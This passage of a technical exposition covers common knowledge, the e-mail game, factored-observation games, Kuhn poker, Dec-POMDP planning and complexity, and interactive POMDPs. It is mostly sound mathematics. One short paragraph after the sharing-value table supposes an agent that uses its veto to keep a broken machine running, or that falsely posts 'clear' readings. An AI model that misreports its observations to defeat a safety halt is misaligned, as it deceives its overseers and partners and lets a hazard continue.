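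*Common knowledge revisited* states that, with k muddy children, the father's statement turns Eᵏ⁻¹p into common knowledge of p, although Eᵏp would be enough for the children's reasoning. With two children, the father could whisper p to each of them while the other secretly overheard. Each would then know that the other knew p, and the same reasoning would work, although neither would know that the other had overheard her being told. If he whispered to each with nobody listening, the children would learn nothing new.

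In the coordinated attack problem, no finite level of mutual knowledge is enough. Two generals must attack together or not at all, and they can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may capture. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved that, under any correct plan, whenever the generals attack, it is common knowledge that they are attacking. Unreliable messengers cannot create that common knowledge. Whoever sent the last message to arrive cannot tell whether it arrived, and so cannot distinguish the actual situation from one in which one fewer message got through. The same reasoning applies to each earlier message, back to the case where none got through. A plan that never lets one general attack alone therefore never lets either attack. Halpern and Moses also show, in *Knowledge and common knowledge in a distributed environment*, that practical computer networks cannot strictly attain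 common knowledge, and they propose weaker variants that networks often can attain.

### The e-mail game

The generals accept no risk. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, considers players who instead weigh gains against losses. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* presents the game with two players, Lizzi and Joanna, who each choose A or B. Both should choose A in situation ω₁, which has probability 0.51, and B in situation ω₂, which has probability 0.49. Only Lizzi learns which situation they are in. In ω₂, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, and the two computers then automatically confirm each message they receive until one gets lost. Each message is lost with probability ε. Each player then sees how many messages her own computer sent.

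Suppose ε is 0.01, so that an exchange lasts 100 messages on average. A player who chooses B gets −4, unless both choose B in ω₂, in which case each gets 2. A player who chooses A gets 2 if both choose A in ω₁, and 0 otherwise.

1. If Lizzi's count is 0, the situation is ω₁. She chooses A, because B would certainly cost her 4.
2. If Joanna's count is 0, either the situation is ω₁, with probability 0.51, or it is ω₂ and the first message got lost, with probability 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049. The probability of ω₁ is then 0.51/0.5149, about 0.99, so Joanna chooses A.
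3. If Lizzi's count is 1, she knows that the situation is ω₂. Either her message got lost, with probability 0.01, or Joanna's confirmation did, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first is slightly more likely, at 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 0.503. In that case Joanna's count is 0 and she chooses A. B therefore earns Lizzi at most 0.497 × 2 − 0.503 × 4, about −1.0, while A earns at least 0. She chooses A.
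4. If Joanna's count is 1, the same calculation applies to her, since Lizzi's count is slightly more likely to be 1 than 2. She chooses A as well.

The same argument applies to every higher count. Even if both screens show 50, so that both players know the situation is ω₂, each knows that the other knows it, and so on for many levels, both choose A and earn nothing. If ω₂ were common knowledge, both could choose B and earn 2. A more reliable network would not help, because the 0.503 in the third step is 1/(2 − ε), which is above one half for every positive ε.

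The result depends on the players' separate interests. If each chose B whenever her count was at least 1, they would fail to coordinate only when the first message got lost, and over both situations they would earn about 1.97 and 1.99 on average, compared with 1.02 from always choosing A. This rule is unstable because Lizzi, at a count of 1, does better for herself by switching to A. If the players instead shared one payoff, so that both lost 4 whenever only one chose B, she would stay with B, because the expected payoff would be about −1.0 from staying and −2.0 from switching. The two agents with the machine share their reward, so the lack of common knowledge need not stop them from coordinating this way.

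The order in which the news arrives also matters. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both players in the same way, and they can coordinate even though neither can be sure that the other knows. With the payoffs above, suppose a mediator sends each player one message in ω₂, and each message is lost independently with probability ε = 0.01. If both players plan to play B when they receive a message, a player who receives hers expects 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94 from B. The plan remains stable for any ε up to one third. In the original game, messages go back and forth, so a player waiting for a confirmation thinks it slightly more likely than not that the other is one step behind. *Faulty Communication* finds that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic message timing, and with more than two players who meet in public but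 never all at once.

### Splitting each observation in two

The tuple that defines a POSG has no entry for whether an observation is public. Kovařík and colleagues add one in the factored-observation stochastic game, or FOSG:

⟨N, W, p, wᵢₙᵢₜ, A, T, R, O⟩

| Entry | What it is | In the machine example with the lamp |
|---|---|---|
| N | the agents | two agents |
| W | the world states | the machine's condition, and whether each sensor errs this time |
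| p | the player function: which agents act in each world state | both agents, in every state but the first |
| wᵢₙᵢₜ | the initial state, in which nobody acts | a starting state, from which chance moves to a sound machine |
| A | the joint actions; the legal ones can differ between states | a vote by each agent |
| T | the transition distribution | as before |
| R | the reward function for each agent | as before |
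| O | the observation function, in private and public parts | private: the agent's own sensor reading; public: whether the lamp is lit |

The player function allows agents to take turns. An agent who is not active in a state has a single dummy action there. When the world moves from w to w′ under the joint action a, the observation function produces

O(w, a, w′) = (O_priv(1), …, O_priv(n), O_pub)

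and agent i receives the pair Oᵢ = (O_priv(i), O_pub). It can tell which part is which. A POSG is the special case in which the public part is always empty and everyone acts in every state after the first.

A history is the sequence of world states and joint actions since the start. The public state is the sequence of public observations along a history. The public tree contains all possible public states, and each state's children extend it by one public observation.

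One round with the machine has 20 possible histories. If both agents vote run, the lamp stays dark, and the machine's condition and the two readings can combine in eight ways. Each of the other three pairs of votes lights the lamp and leaves the machine sound, with four possible pairs of readings, which gives the other 12 histories. Each agent has six possible information states, but there are only two public states, lit and dark.

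Every information state contains all the public observations so far, so an agent can always distinguish two histories that have different public states. A chain of histories, each indistinguishable to some agent from the one before, therefore stays within the current public state, which makes the public state common knowledge. The number of steps so far is also common knowledge, because Kovařík and colleagues require every transition to give every agent an observation, even an empty one.

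A fact can be common knowledge without being public. Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, describes a card game with only four possible deals, written here with player 1's card first: (A, A), (K, A), (K, K) and (Q, Q). The only public observation is that the dealer has dealt, so all four deals belong to one public state. But a player with a queen knows that the other has one too, so after (Q, Q) both queens are common knowledge. Player 2 cannot distinguish (A, A) from (K, A), and player 1 cannot distinguish (K, A) from (K, K), but neither player can confuse any of these three deals with (Q, Q). After any of the three, it is therefore common knowledge that nobody has a queen.

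To find this out, the players have to reason about each other's reasoning. They don't need to do that to find the public state, because each agent can read it from its own record. Schmid notes that in many games, including all his other examples, public observations determine everything that is common knowledge about the current position.

An agent also sometimes cannot tell whether a fact is public without remembering how it learned it. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a traveller who knows that a friend would gladly pick them up from the airport, while the friend knows that the traveller would like a lift. Unless the two have talked about it, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

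### Kuhn poker from three views

Kuhn poker is a small game with a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card face down. Player 1 checks or bets one more chip. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds or calls. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks or bets, and player 1 then folds or calls any bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

Suppose player 1 has the queen, player 2 has the jack, and player 1 bets. Schmid describes this moment from several points of view, which differ in how much of the information they include:

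| View | What it contains | Deals that fit |
|---|---|---|
| The world | the bet, player 1's queen, player 2's jack | 1 |
| Player 1 | the bet, player 1's queen | 2 |
| Player 2 | the bet, player 2's jack | 2 |
| The public | the bet | 6 |

The size of the game depends on whether we count world histories, a player's information states or public states. Between the deal and the end of the game, a player has to decide in four betting situations: at the opening, after a check, after a bet, and after a check followed by a bet. Six deals are possible, so there are 24 world histories in which a player has to decide. Each player has 12 information states, one for each card in each situation. The public tree has four public states, one for each situation.

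Nothing about who holds which card is common knowledge. If player 1 has the queen and player 2 has the jack, player 1 considers it possible that player 2 has the king. If player 2 did have the king, player 2 would consider it possible that player 1 has the jack, and the chain continues through all six deals back to the first. In the original deal, both players know that player 2 does not have the queen, but this is not common knowledge, because player 2 thinks player 1 may have the king, in which case player 1 would not know it.

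The counts differ far more in larger games. For limit Texas hold'em, where each player has two hidden cards and bets have fixed sizes, Schmid counts about 3 × 10¹⁷ histories, 3 × 10¹⁴ information states and 3 × 10¹¹ public states. Each count is smaller than the one before by a factor of about a thousand, roughly the number of two-card hands a player might hold.

### What a game tree leaves out

Game theorists usually model poker with a game tree, also called an extensive-form game. The classical version groups the histories that a player cannot tell apart into information sets, but only for the player about to move. In Kuhn poker, each player has 12 information states but is about to move in only 6 of them, so the classical tree omits the other 6. The tree also doesn't record when a player learned something or who else saw it.

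Two different games can therefore have the same classical tree. Suppose a coin lands, player 1 sees it and moves, and then player 2 moves, also knowing how it landed. In one version, both players watch the coin land, so the result is public while player 1 is choosing. In the other, it is not yet public, because the dealer shows player 2 the coin only after player 1 has moved. Player 2 has the same information sets in both versions because the tree records player 2's information only at player 2's turn.

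Researchers have tried to reconstruct public states from classical trees. Kovařík and colleagues applied the best existing method to limit Texas hold'em and followed a history in which both players make only the default bets. The method found five public states along it instead of the expected 12, and those five did not match the rounds of the game.

The remedy is to augment the tree with information sets for every player at every history and to group the histories into public sets. Kovařík and colleagues prove that every FOSG unrolls into an augmented tree that has perfect recall and in which no public set contains both a history and a later continuation of it. Conversely, every augmented tree with these properties comes from some FOSG. A second theorem shows that removing the public sets and the waiting players' information from an unrolled FOSG always gives a classical tree with perfect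 recall and trackable time, and that every classical tree with these two properties arises in this way.

A game is "timeable", or has trackable time, if one can assign every history a time such that each move takes at least one unit and all histories in the same information set have the same time. For example, a game is not timeable if a coin determines whether the dealer asks Ann or Bob first, and neither player learns the result or whether the other has already answered. Each player's two possible positions are in the same information set, so they must have the same time. But Ann's time must be earlier than Bob's if she goes first and later if he does, so no assignment of times works.

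Kovařík and colleagues argue that no real game against people is like this, because people notice time passing. The argument is weaker for programs, because a server could call two programs in random order without giving either one the time, which would put them in Ann and Bob's position. A modeller could represent such a case by allowing some transitions without an observation, but Kovařík and colleagues leave this out of the basic model because it complicates the corresponding trees.

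In *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making (Extended Abstract)*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues diagram how all these models are related. They describe the step from the augmented tree to the classical one as a loss that cannot, in general, be reversed.

### Information that is public to some

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players hold their cards facing outwards, so each player sees everyone's cards except their own. With three players, the second and third both see the first player's cards, and each knows that the other sees them. The cards are public to these two but hidden from the first. The basic FOSG has no way to mark information as public to only some of the agents, because each observation goes either to one agent or to all.

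Kovařík and colleagues describe an extension that gives every group P of agents its own observation O_P. Each agent receives the observations of all the groups it belongs to, labelled by group. Three players, for example, form seven groups: three single players, three pairs and all three together. The basic model is the special case in which only the single players and the full group receive observations. The extension would also suit the private messages in the hidden-role games described earlier. All players would observe that one player wrote to another, but only those two would observe the text.

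### Does the split add anything?

Kovařík and colleagues prove that the split into private and public parts makes no difference to the game itself. Moving the public part of each observation into every agent's private part turns a FOSG into a POSG in which each agent has the same information and choices, with the same outcomes. Any result about POSGs therefore also holds for FOSGs.

One argument for separating public from private information in the model is that planning algorithms can use the separation to break a large game into smaller ones. Each agent needs to consider only situations compatible with the public state, and knows that the others can do the same. If the model doesn't keep the separation, the algorithm has to recover it first.

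How hard this is depends on the game. It is easy with the machine, because the observation function always gives both agents the same lamp reading, and comparing their possible observations shows this immediately. It is harder when common knowledge builds up over many steps, because the algorithm has to compare whole records. After 20 rounds in which the machine keeps running, each agent could have any of about a million sequences of sensor readings, which makes about 10¹² pairs. Sokota and colleagues likewise say they work with public knowledge because of the computation needed to find common knowledge. An agent that learns purely from experience, without a model of the game, cannot make the comparison. The split is also sometimes impossible to recover from a classical game tree, even with unlimited computation. The objection is therefore right about what the agents can achieve in principle,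 but it leaves out the work of finding good policies.

The split relies on the modeller to label observations correctly. If one agent sometimes looks away from the lamp, the lamp's readings belong in the private observations, even if both agents see them 99 times out of 100. Labelling them public would wrongly assume that each agent is certain about what the other knows, and the e-mail game shows that agents with separate interests may then behave quite differently from what the model predicts.

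## Planning from public information, and how hard it is

A team can plan around public observations directly, but private ones are harder to use. Suppose both agents in the machine example vote run in the first step, each then gets a sensor reading, and one vote remains. An agent with only its own alarm to go on would let the machine run, because its belief of 0.31 is below the 0.5 at which halting pays. But if both agents have seen an alarm, the pooled readings give

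P(broken | two alarms) = 0.1 × 0.8² / (0.1 × 0.8² + 0.9 × 0.2²) = 0.064 / 0.100 = 0.64,

and the team should halt. Neither agent can tell this case from the one in which only its own sensor gave an alarm.

### The common-information approach

*Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) shows how to turn a team problem of this kind into a problem with a single decision-maker. In its model, each agent has a local memory, and all agents can read a shared memory. After every action, each agent sends some of its local information to the shared memory, following a protocol fixed in advance. The shared memory keeps everything it receives. The method has five steps.

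1. Split what each agent knows into two parts. The common information c is the content of the shared memory. Agent i's private information pᵢ is its latest observation and whatever is in its local memory.
2. Imagine a coordinator who sees c and none of the private information.
3. Let the coordinator give each agent a prescription gᵢ, which is a rule that maps every possible value of pᵢ to an action. The coordinator does not know what agent i has seen, so it decides what agent i should do in each case. Agent i then looks up its own case and takes the action gᵢ(pᵢ).
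4. Solve the coordinator's problem, which is a POMDP. The hidden state consists of the world state and everyone's private information, the actions are joint prescriptions, and the observations are the new entries in the shared memory.
5. Translate the solution back into one policy for each agent.

The coordinator's belief is a distribution over everything it cannot see:

Π(s, p₁, …, pₙ) = P(s, p₁, …, pₙ | c, all prescriptions so far)

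The best value with t steps to go then follows from the best value with one step fewer, as in any POMDP:

Vₜ(Π) = max E[ R(s, g₁(p₁), …, gₙ(pₙ)) + Vₜ₋₁(Π′) ]

The maximum runs over all joint prescriptions, and Π′ is the belief after the next entries in the shared memory.

The coordinator's choices depend only on the common information and on a strategy that the team settles beforehand, so every agent can work out all the prescriptions and apply its own. The team therefore doesn't need an actual coordinator. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any policies for the original team correspond to a coordinator strategy with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

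Their smallest example shows how much the coordinator reduces the search. Two agents see a common binary signal, each also sees a private one, and each chooses between two actions. An agent can face four combinations of signals, so it has 2⁴ = 16 policies, and a search through all pairs of policies evaluates 16² = 256. The coordinator can treat the two values of the common signal separately. For each value, an agent has only four prescriptions, so there are 16 pairs to evaluate per value and 32 in total.

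The approach also shows that there is always an optimal joint policy in which each agent acts only on its private information and Π, rather than on the full public record. The person-by-person approach, an older method from control theory, improves one agent's policy at a time while the others stay fixed. Nayyar and colleagues point out that this method cannot establish the result. If agent 2 bases its actions on the whole public record, agent 1 may need the whole record to predict agent 2, so the agents have to switch to Π together.

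Person-by-person improvement can also get stuck. If both agents always vote stop, the machine never runs and the team earns nothing. Neither agent can improve this result alone, because one stop vote halts the machine.

*Decentralized stochastic control* (2013) credits the general approach to Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. It also lists variants that others had used for particular ways of sharing information, such as revealing the state after a delay or pooling information at regular intervals.

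### What sharing is worth in the machine example

If the two agents share nothing, the coordinator has no observations. Each agent has four possible prescriptions: always vote run, always vote stop, vote stop only at an alarm, or vote stop only at a clear reading. The best of the 16 pairs has both agents always vote run, which makes the last vote worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80. If one agent votes stop only at an alarm, the value falls to 0.72 − 0.02 = 0.70, and if both do, it falls to 0.57. Voting stop at an alarm prevents some runs of a broken machine but halts a sound one too often.

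If both agents post their readings where the other can see them, no private information remains and the prescriptions are just votes. The team halts the machine after two alarms and runs it otherwise, because one alarm and one clear reading cancel out, leaving the probability of a breakdown at 0.1. The machine is sound and runs with probability 0.9 × 0.96 = 0.864, and is broken and runs with probability 0.1 × 0.36 = 0.036, so the value is 0.864 − 0.036 = 0.828.

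One posted reading is enough to achieve this, for example if only agent 1 posts. When agent 1 posts an alarm, the coordinator tells it to vote run and tells agent 2 to vote stop if agent 2's own sensor also gives an alarm. When agent 1 posts a clear reading, the coordinator tells both to vote run. This works because agent 2 has all the evidence and its vote alone can halt the machine.

The team can do without communication if its voting rule changes so that the machine halts only when both agents vote stop. Each agent can then vote stop at its own alarm, and the machine halts exactly when there are two alarms.

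| Arrangement | Best joint policy | Value of the last vote | Chance of running broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing shared; one stop vote halts | both always vote run | 0.80 | 10% |
| Both readings posted; one stop vote halts | halt after two alarms | 0.828 | 3.6% |
| Agent 1's reading posted; one stop vote halts | agent 2 votes stop after two alarms | 0.828 | 3.6% |
| Nothing shared; halting takes two stop votes | each votes stop at its own alarm | 0.828 | 3.6% |

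Sharing increases the value by less than 4% but cuts the chance of running a broken machine by almost two thirds. The team could also run the broken machine less often than the 10% in the first row by accepting more needless halts. If the penalty for running a broken machine were more than 2.25, instead of 1, one agent should vote stop at its own alarm even without sharing. The team would then run a broken machine only 2% of the time but halt a sound one 18% of the time.

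Under the two-vote rule, if both agents always vote run, neither can change the outcome by voting stop alone. A team that starts from these policies and improves them one agent at a time therefore stays at 0.80 and never reaches 0.828. The rule also gives every agent a veto over halting, which the "output" type described earlier could use to keep a broken machine running.

Such an agent could also post "clear" every time, whatever its reading. If the others believed these posts, the machine would always run and the figures would return to 0.80 and 10%. Nayyar and colleagues' model excludes this because the protocol sends the actual readings.

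### What the coordinator's belief is about

With two votes left, halting is worth more, as it was for the lone operator, and the coordinator now does best by treating the agents differently. At the first vote, one agent, say agent 2, votes stop if it sees an alarm, while agent 1 votes run whatever it sees. At the last vote, both vote run. This plan is worth about 1.52 over the two votes, compared with 1.42 if neither agent ever votes stop and 1.45 if each agent votes stop when it sees an alarm at the first vote.

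Suppose the agents also have the lamp, which lights whenever the machine halts. If it stays dark after the first of these votes, both agents can infer that agent 2 saw a clear reading, and the probability that the machine is now broken is 0.12. If the coordinator had told both agents always to vote run, they could infer nothing about the readings from a dark lamp, and the probability would be 0.19. The coordinator's belief therefore depends on the prescriptions as well as the public observation, which is the same in both cases.

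Researchers use several names for beliefs of this kind. In *On Convex Optimal Value Functions For POSGs*, Cunha, Castellini and colleagues (2023) imagine a trusted third party who plans for all the agents at once, and call its belief an occupancy state. Research on card games often uses the term "public belief state".

| Object | Distribution over | Given |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's belief in a POMDP | the world state | that agent's information state |
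| The coordinator's belief Π | the world state and everyone's private information | the common information and past prescriptions |
| Occupancy state | the world state and every agent's actions and observations so far | what the central planner knows |
| Public belief state | the agents' possible information states, or the histories behind them | the public state and everyone's policy |

If the local memories keep everything the agents have not shared, Π covers the same possibilities as an occupancy state. If nothing is public, the belief depends only on the starting distribution and the plan, so a planner can compute it before the agents act.

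Kuhn poker provides a small example of a public belief state. Before the first move, all six deals are equally likely. Suppose player 1 always bets with a king, never with a queen, and one time in three with a jack. After a bet, the public belief assigns probability 3/8 to each of the two deals where player 1 has a king, 1/8 to each of the two where player 1 has a jack, and 0 to the two where player 1 has a queen. Both players can compute this distribution without looking at their own cards if they know player 1's policy.

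Poker players are opponents, so no coordinator could choose prescriptions that suit them both. The same construction can still be used to calculate an equilibrium, which is a set of policies from which no player gains by deviating alone. At each public belief, the players choose prescriptions against each other. Cunha and colleagues prove that the optimal value is a convex function of the occupancy state, written in a suitable form, for games between two opponents, for teams, and for games in which a leader commits to a policy before a follower responds. This extends Smallwood and Sondik's result for a single agent and lets an algorithm use the values found at some beliefs to bound the values at others.

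The amount of computation the belief requires depends on how much private information accumulates. In Texas hold'em, a player's two hidden cards never change. Two players can hold about 1.6 million different pairs of hands before any shared cards appear, and a computer can store a probability for each pair. In the machine example without sharing, each agent's private record grows with every reading. After k readings each, there are 2ᵏ possible records for agent 1, 2ᵏ for agent 2 and two possible conditions of the machine, so the belief covers 2 × 4ᵏ combinations. That is eight after one reading each and about two million after ten. To update the belief, the planner has to work out which actions the prescriptions would have produced in every combination.

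### Why the general problem is hard

The number of prescriptions grows even faster than the belief. After k readings, an agent with 2ᵏ possible records and two actions has 2 to the power 2ᵏ prescriptions, which is four after one reading, 256 after three, and more than four billion after five. The common-information approach turns the team's problem into a POMDP, but this POMDP can be vastly larger than the original problem's description.

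Complexity theory compares problems by how the effort of solving them grows with the length of their description. The standard question is whether any policy achieves a total reward of at least K within a given number of steps. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this question is PSPACE-complete for a POMDP. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially, and a complete problem is at least as hard as any other in its class. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2013, first presented in 2000) that the question is NEXP-complete for a Dec-POMDP with two or more agents. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time. Both results assume that the number of steps is smaller than the number of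 world states.

Most researchers believe that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it. NEXP-complete problems provably have none. Exact algorithms for POMDPs take exponential time in the worst case. Bernstein and colleagues expect those for Dec-POMDPs to take doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power 2ⁿ.

The proof uses a tiling puzzle. The input is a set of square tile types, rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other, and a number n. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of these types can fill an n × n grid without breaking a rule. Writing n takes only about log n digits, so a short input can specify an enormous grid. Ten binary digits are enough for a grid with about a million positions.

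Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle into a team problem that resembles the separate questioning of two suspects:

1. Chance picks two positions on the grid, one binary digit at a time. Agent 1 observes the digits of the first position and agent 2 those of the second.
2. Each agent names a tile for its position without knowing the other's position or answer.
3. The reward is 0 if the answers could belong to one valid tiling, and −1 otherwise. Two agents with the same position must name the same tile, agents with neighbouring positions must name tiles that fit together, and an agent 1 that sees the top left corner must name a particular starting tile.

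The world state only needs to record what the check requires, such as whether the positions are equal or adjacent, rather than the positions themselves, so the team problem stays small even if the grid is huge. The agents can guarantee a reward of 0 exactly when a valid tiling exists, because the guarantee requires each agent's policy to describe a complete tiling and the two tilings to agree.

A single agent that saw both positions could choose two tiles that fit together without solving the puzzle. Separated agents each see only one position, so their policies must produce tiles that fit together for every pair of positions they might be given. This need to coordinate across every combination of private observations makes Dec-POMDPs harder than POMDPs.

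The problem can remain just as hard when the agents' combined observations always reveal the world state, a case called a Dec-MDP. The 2000 paper proves NEXP-completeness for Dec-MDPs with three or more agents by adding a third agent that sees everything but can do nothing. It leaves the two-agent case open. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) credits the Dec-MDP result to the 2002 journal version, by Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein, and sets out its own model for two agents. It also cites a 2003 result by Zinovi Rabinovich and colleagues that even approximating the best solution stays in the same complexity class.

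Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved in 1999 that, over an infinite horizon, it is undecidable whether some policy for a POMDP reaches a given value K. A Dec-POMDP with one agent is a POMDP, so the result also holds for teams. With discounted rewards, however, an algorithm can approximate the best value as closely as desired by ignoring rewards after a certain step. If each reward lies between −1 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, the best value over 104 steps is within 0.1 of the best value over an infinite horizon. The algorithm may still take far too long, and it cannot always determine whether the true value is just above or just below K.

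### When sharing makes planning easier

Liu and Zhang give conditions under which an algorithm can find approximate equilibria in quasi-polynomial time. This is slower than polynomial time, because the exponent grows with the logarithm of the problem's size instead of staying constant, but it is far faster than exponential time.

Their first condition is that the agents share information in certain ways. In one pattern, every agent learns the others' observations and actions one step later, so only its newest observation is private. In another, agent 2 sees agent 1's observations immediately, while agent 1 sees agent 2's one step later. These patterns also remove the problem with the dark lamp, because the common belief follows from the shared record alone, whatever policies the agents used. An algorithm can therefore work backwards from the last step without first guessing the earlier policies.

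The second condition is that the agents' joint observations are informative about the world state. For any two distributions b and b′ over world states, the distributions of observations they produce must satisfy

‖Oᵀb − Oᵀb′‖₁ ≥ γ ‖b − b′‖₁

for some γ above 0. The bars denote the sum of the absolute differences between probabilities. For the machine, γ is 0.6, both for one sensor and for the two together. If the sensors gave alarms at random regardless of the machine's condition, γ would be 0.

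The conditions work together because informative observations gradually make old evidence irrelevant. Suppose one planner starts with a probability of 0.1 that the machine is broken and another with 0.5. After both see two clear readings, their probabilities fall to about 0.007 and 0.059, so the gap shrinks from 0.4 to about 0.05. Liu and Zhang's algorithm therefore keeps only the last L steps of the shared record and starts its belief from a uniform distribution. An L proportional to log(S/ε)/γ⁴, where S is the number of world states, is enough for an average error of at most ε.

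Sharing moves information from the private part to the common part without reducing the total, and this truncation then compresses the common part. If every agent instead remembers everything, the common and private information at step h can together take at least (OA)ʰ⁻¹ forms, where O and A are the numbers of joint observations and joint actions. The machine has four of each, which gives about 10¹² forms by the eleventh step.

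The algorithm must also avoid listing every prescription. In Liu and Zhang's example, an agent with two actions, three possible values of private information and two of common information has 2⁶ = 64 deterministic policies. Treating the common values separately leaves 2³ = 8 prescriptions for each. Liu and Zhang instead describe a prescription by the probability of each action for each private value, which takes only 2 × 3 = 6 numbers. The expected reward is linear in one agent's numbers when the other agents' numbers are fixed, so standard methods can find an equilibrium.

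Dropping either condition makes the problem PSPACE-hard again, and Liu and Zhang prove both cases by adding an idle agent to an arbitrary POMDP. To show that sharing alone is not enough, they add an agent that has one action and learns nothing new. Even if the agents share everything, they still have to solve the original POMDP. To show that informative observations alone are not enough, they add an agent that sees the world state perfectly but again has only one action. The joint observations now reveal the state, so γ is 1, but the agent that knows the state cannot act on it or communicate it. In the machine example, this agent would be an engineer who can see the fault but has no vote and no way to report it.

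The algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium, which for a team can be much worse than the best joint policy. For example, the two agents who always vote stop are in equilibrium, with a value of 0. Finding the best joint policy is NP-hard even when agents share everything after one step and their joint observations reveal the world state exactly. It is already hard in a one-step problem, where each agent has to act before anyone has shared anything.

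Extra structure, such as nested information, can remove this difficulty. Information is nested when the agents can be ranked so that each knows everything the lower-ranked agents know, as when agent 1 posts its reading and agent 2 keeps its own. An algorithm can then optimise the agents' choices one after another. Liu and Zhang also prove quasi-polynomial bounds for learning, where the algorithm has to estimate the unknown transition and observation probabilities by running the system.

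Liu and Zhang guarantee accuracy only on average over the records that actually occur, so the belief can be badly wrong after a very rare public record. They explain that requiring uniform accuracy could make the compressed record too large. An average guarantee is reasonable for maximizing expected reward. But if a hazard mostly follows rare sequences of events, the belief can be inaccurate when the hazard is most likely, even if the average error is small.

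### What the worst case means for a particular system

The hardness results show that no algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP quickly, but a particular one may still be easy. The last vote in the machine example takes 16 evaluations. Goldman and Zilberstein describe an extreme case in which each agent has its own part of the world, its actions and observations do not affect the others' parts, and the team's reward is a sum of separate rewards. If the agents' observations together also reveal the world state, the team can solve one ordinary MDP per agent and combine the answers. Goldman and Zilberstein also find polynomial-time algorithms for less trivial classes, in which agents work towards specified goals.

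Goldman and Zilberstein find that adding a communication channel to a model leaves its worst-case complexity unchanged for every class they consider. Messages in their model can carry a penalty, so the worst case can include problems where sending one is never worthwhile. Communication can still greatly improve what a particular team achieves.

A favourable bound does not guarantee a practical method either. The exponent in Liu and Zhang's bound contains the factor 1/γ⁴, which is about 8 for the machine's sensors but 10,000 when γ is 0.1.

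Checking given policies can also be much easier than finding the best ones. If each agent is a program with ten memory states, the two programs and the machine have at most 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 combined states. Once the programs are fixed, these states form a Markov chain. A computer can then use a table of that size to calculate the probability of running a broken machine at any given step, or of ever doing so. The calculation requires the programs' rules and memory, including any part that one agent hides from the other.

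## Beliefs about other agents' beliefs

Suppose the machine has its lamp, both agents have voted run once, and agent 1's sensor then gives an alarm. Agent 1 believes with probability 0.31 that the machine is broken, and knows that agent 2 votes stop whenever agent 2's sensor gives an alarm. Agent 1 votes run again, and the lamp stays dark. Agent 1 can infer that agent 2 also voted run, so agent 2's reading was clear. A clear reading cancels out an alarm, so agent 1's probability that the machine was broken when they voted falls from 0.31 to 0.10. A sound machine may also have broken during the step, so the probability that the machine is now broken is 0.19 before the next reading.

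Agent 2's vote reveals a private observation only to someone who knows agent 2's policy. If agent 2 always voted run, agent 1 should still have put the probability of a broken machine at 0.31 at the time of the vote. Suppose agent 1 is unsure which kind of partner it has and starts with even odds. The lamp is certain to stay dark if the partner always votes run, and stays dark with probability 0.62 if the partner heeds its alarms. After seeing the lamp stay dark, agent 1 should raise the probability that its partner always votes run from 0.5 to 1/1.62, which is also about 0.62, and put the probability of a broken machine at 0.23.

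### Putting the partner into the state

Piotr Gmytrasiewicz and Prashant Doshi turned this kind of reasoning into a general model, the interactive POMDP, in a 2005 article that they posted online in 2011 as *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. The agent still faces a POMDP, but the hidden state now includes a model of the other agent. That model is either a description of the other agent's belief, rewards, sensors and whatever else determines how it acts on that belief, or just a rule, such as "always vote run".

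Because the other agent's belief may itself be about models, the definition proceeds by levels. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives it in this form, for agent i facing one other agent j:

ISᵢ,₀ = S, and ISᵢ,ₗ = S × Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ for l ≥ 1.

S contains the physical states, Mⱼ,ₗ₋₁ the models of agent j at the level below, and ISᵢ,ₗ the "interactive states" that agent i has beliefs about. A level-0 agent has beliefs only about the machine, a level-1 agent also has beliefs about a level-0 partner's beliefs, and so on.

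Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi also assume that no agent can directly observe or change another's model. Agent 1 can influence what agent 2 believes only through what agent 2 observes. When agent 1 has taken its action and received the observation o₁, it revises its belief about the physical state and the partner's model m by

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(a₂ | m) · T(s′ | s, a) · O₁(o₁ | s′, a) · O₂(o₂ | s′, a).

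The sum runs over every earlier state s and model m, and over every action a₂ and observation o₂ that would turn model m into m′. The symbol ∝ means that agent 1 then rescales the results to sum to 1. The calculation has four parts:

1. For each model, agent 1 works out what such a partner would do, which usually means solving the partner's planning problem.
2. It predicts the next physical state from its own action and each action the partner might have taken.
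3. It gives more weight to the combinations that make its own observation likely. In the machine example, this observation includes the lamp, so a dark lamp rules out every combination in which agent 2 voted stop.
4. It considers each observation the partner might have received and updates the partner's belief accordingly, inside the model.

The fourth part makes the method require a lot of computation. If agent 1 starts with two models of its partner, each new sensor reading that the partner might have received can double the number of models. At level 2, agent 1 must also solve a level-1 problem for every model, and each level-1 problem contains level-0 problems. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* therefore approximates these beliefs by random sampling.

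### The regress

Each agent's expectations depend on the other's. If both tried to hold full and correct beliefs about each other, each would need a belief about its own belief before it had formed that belief. There are three main replies to this objection.

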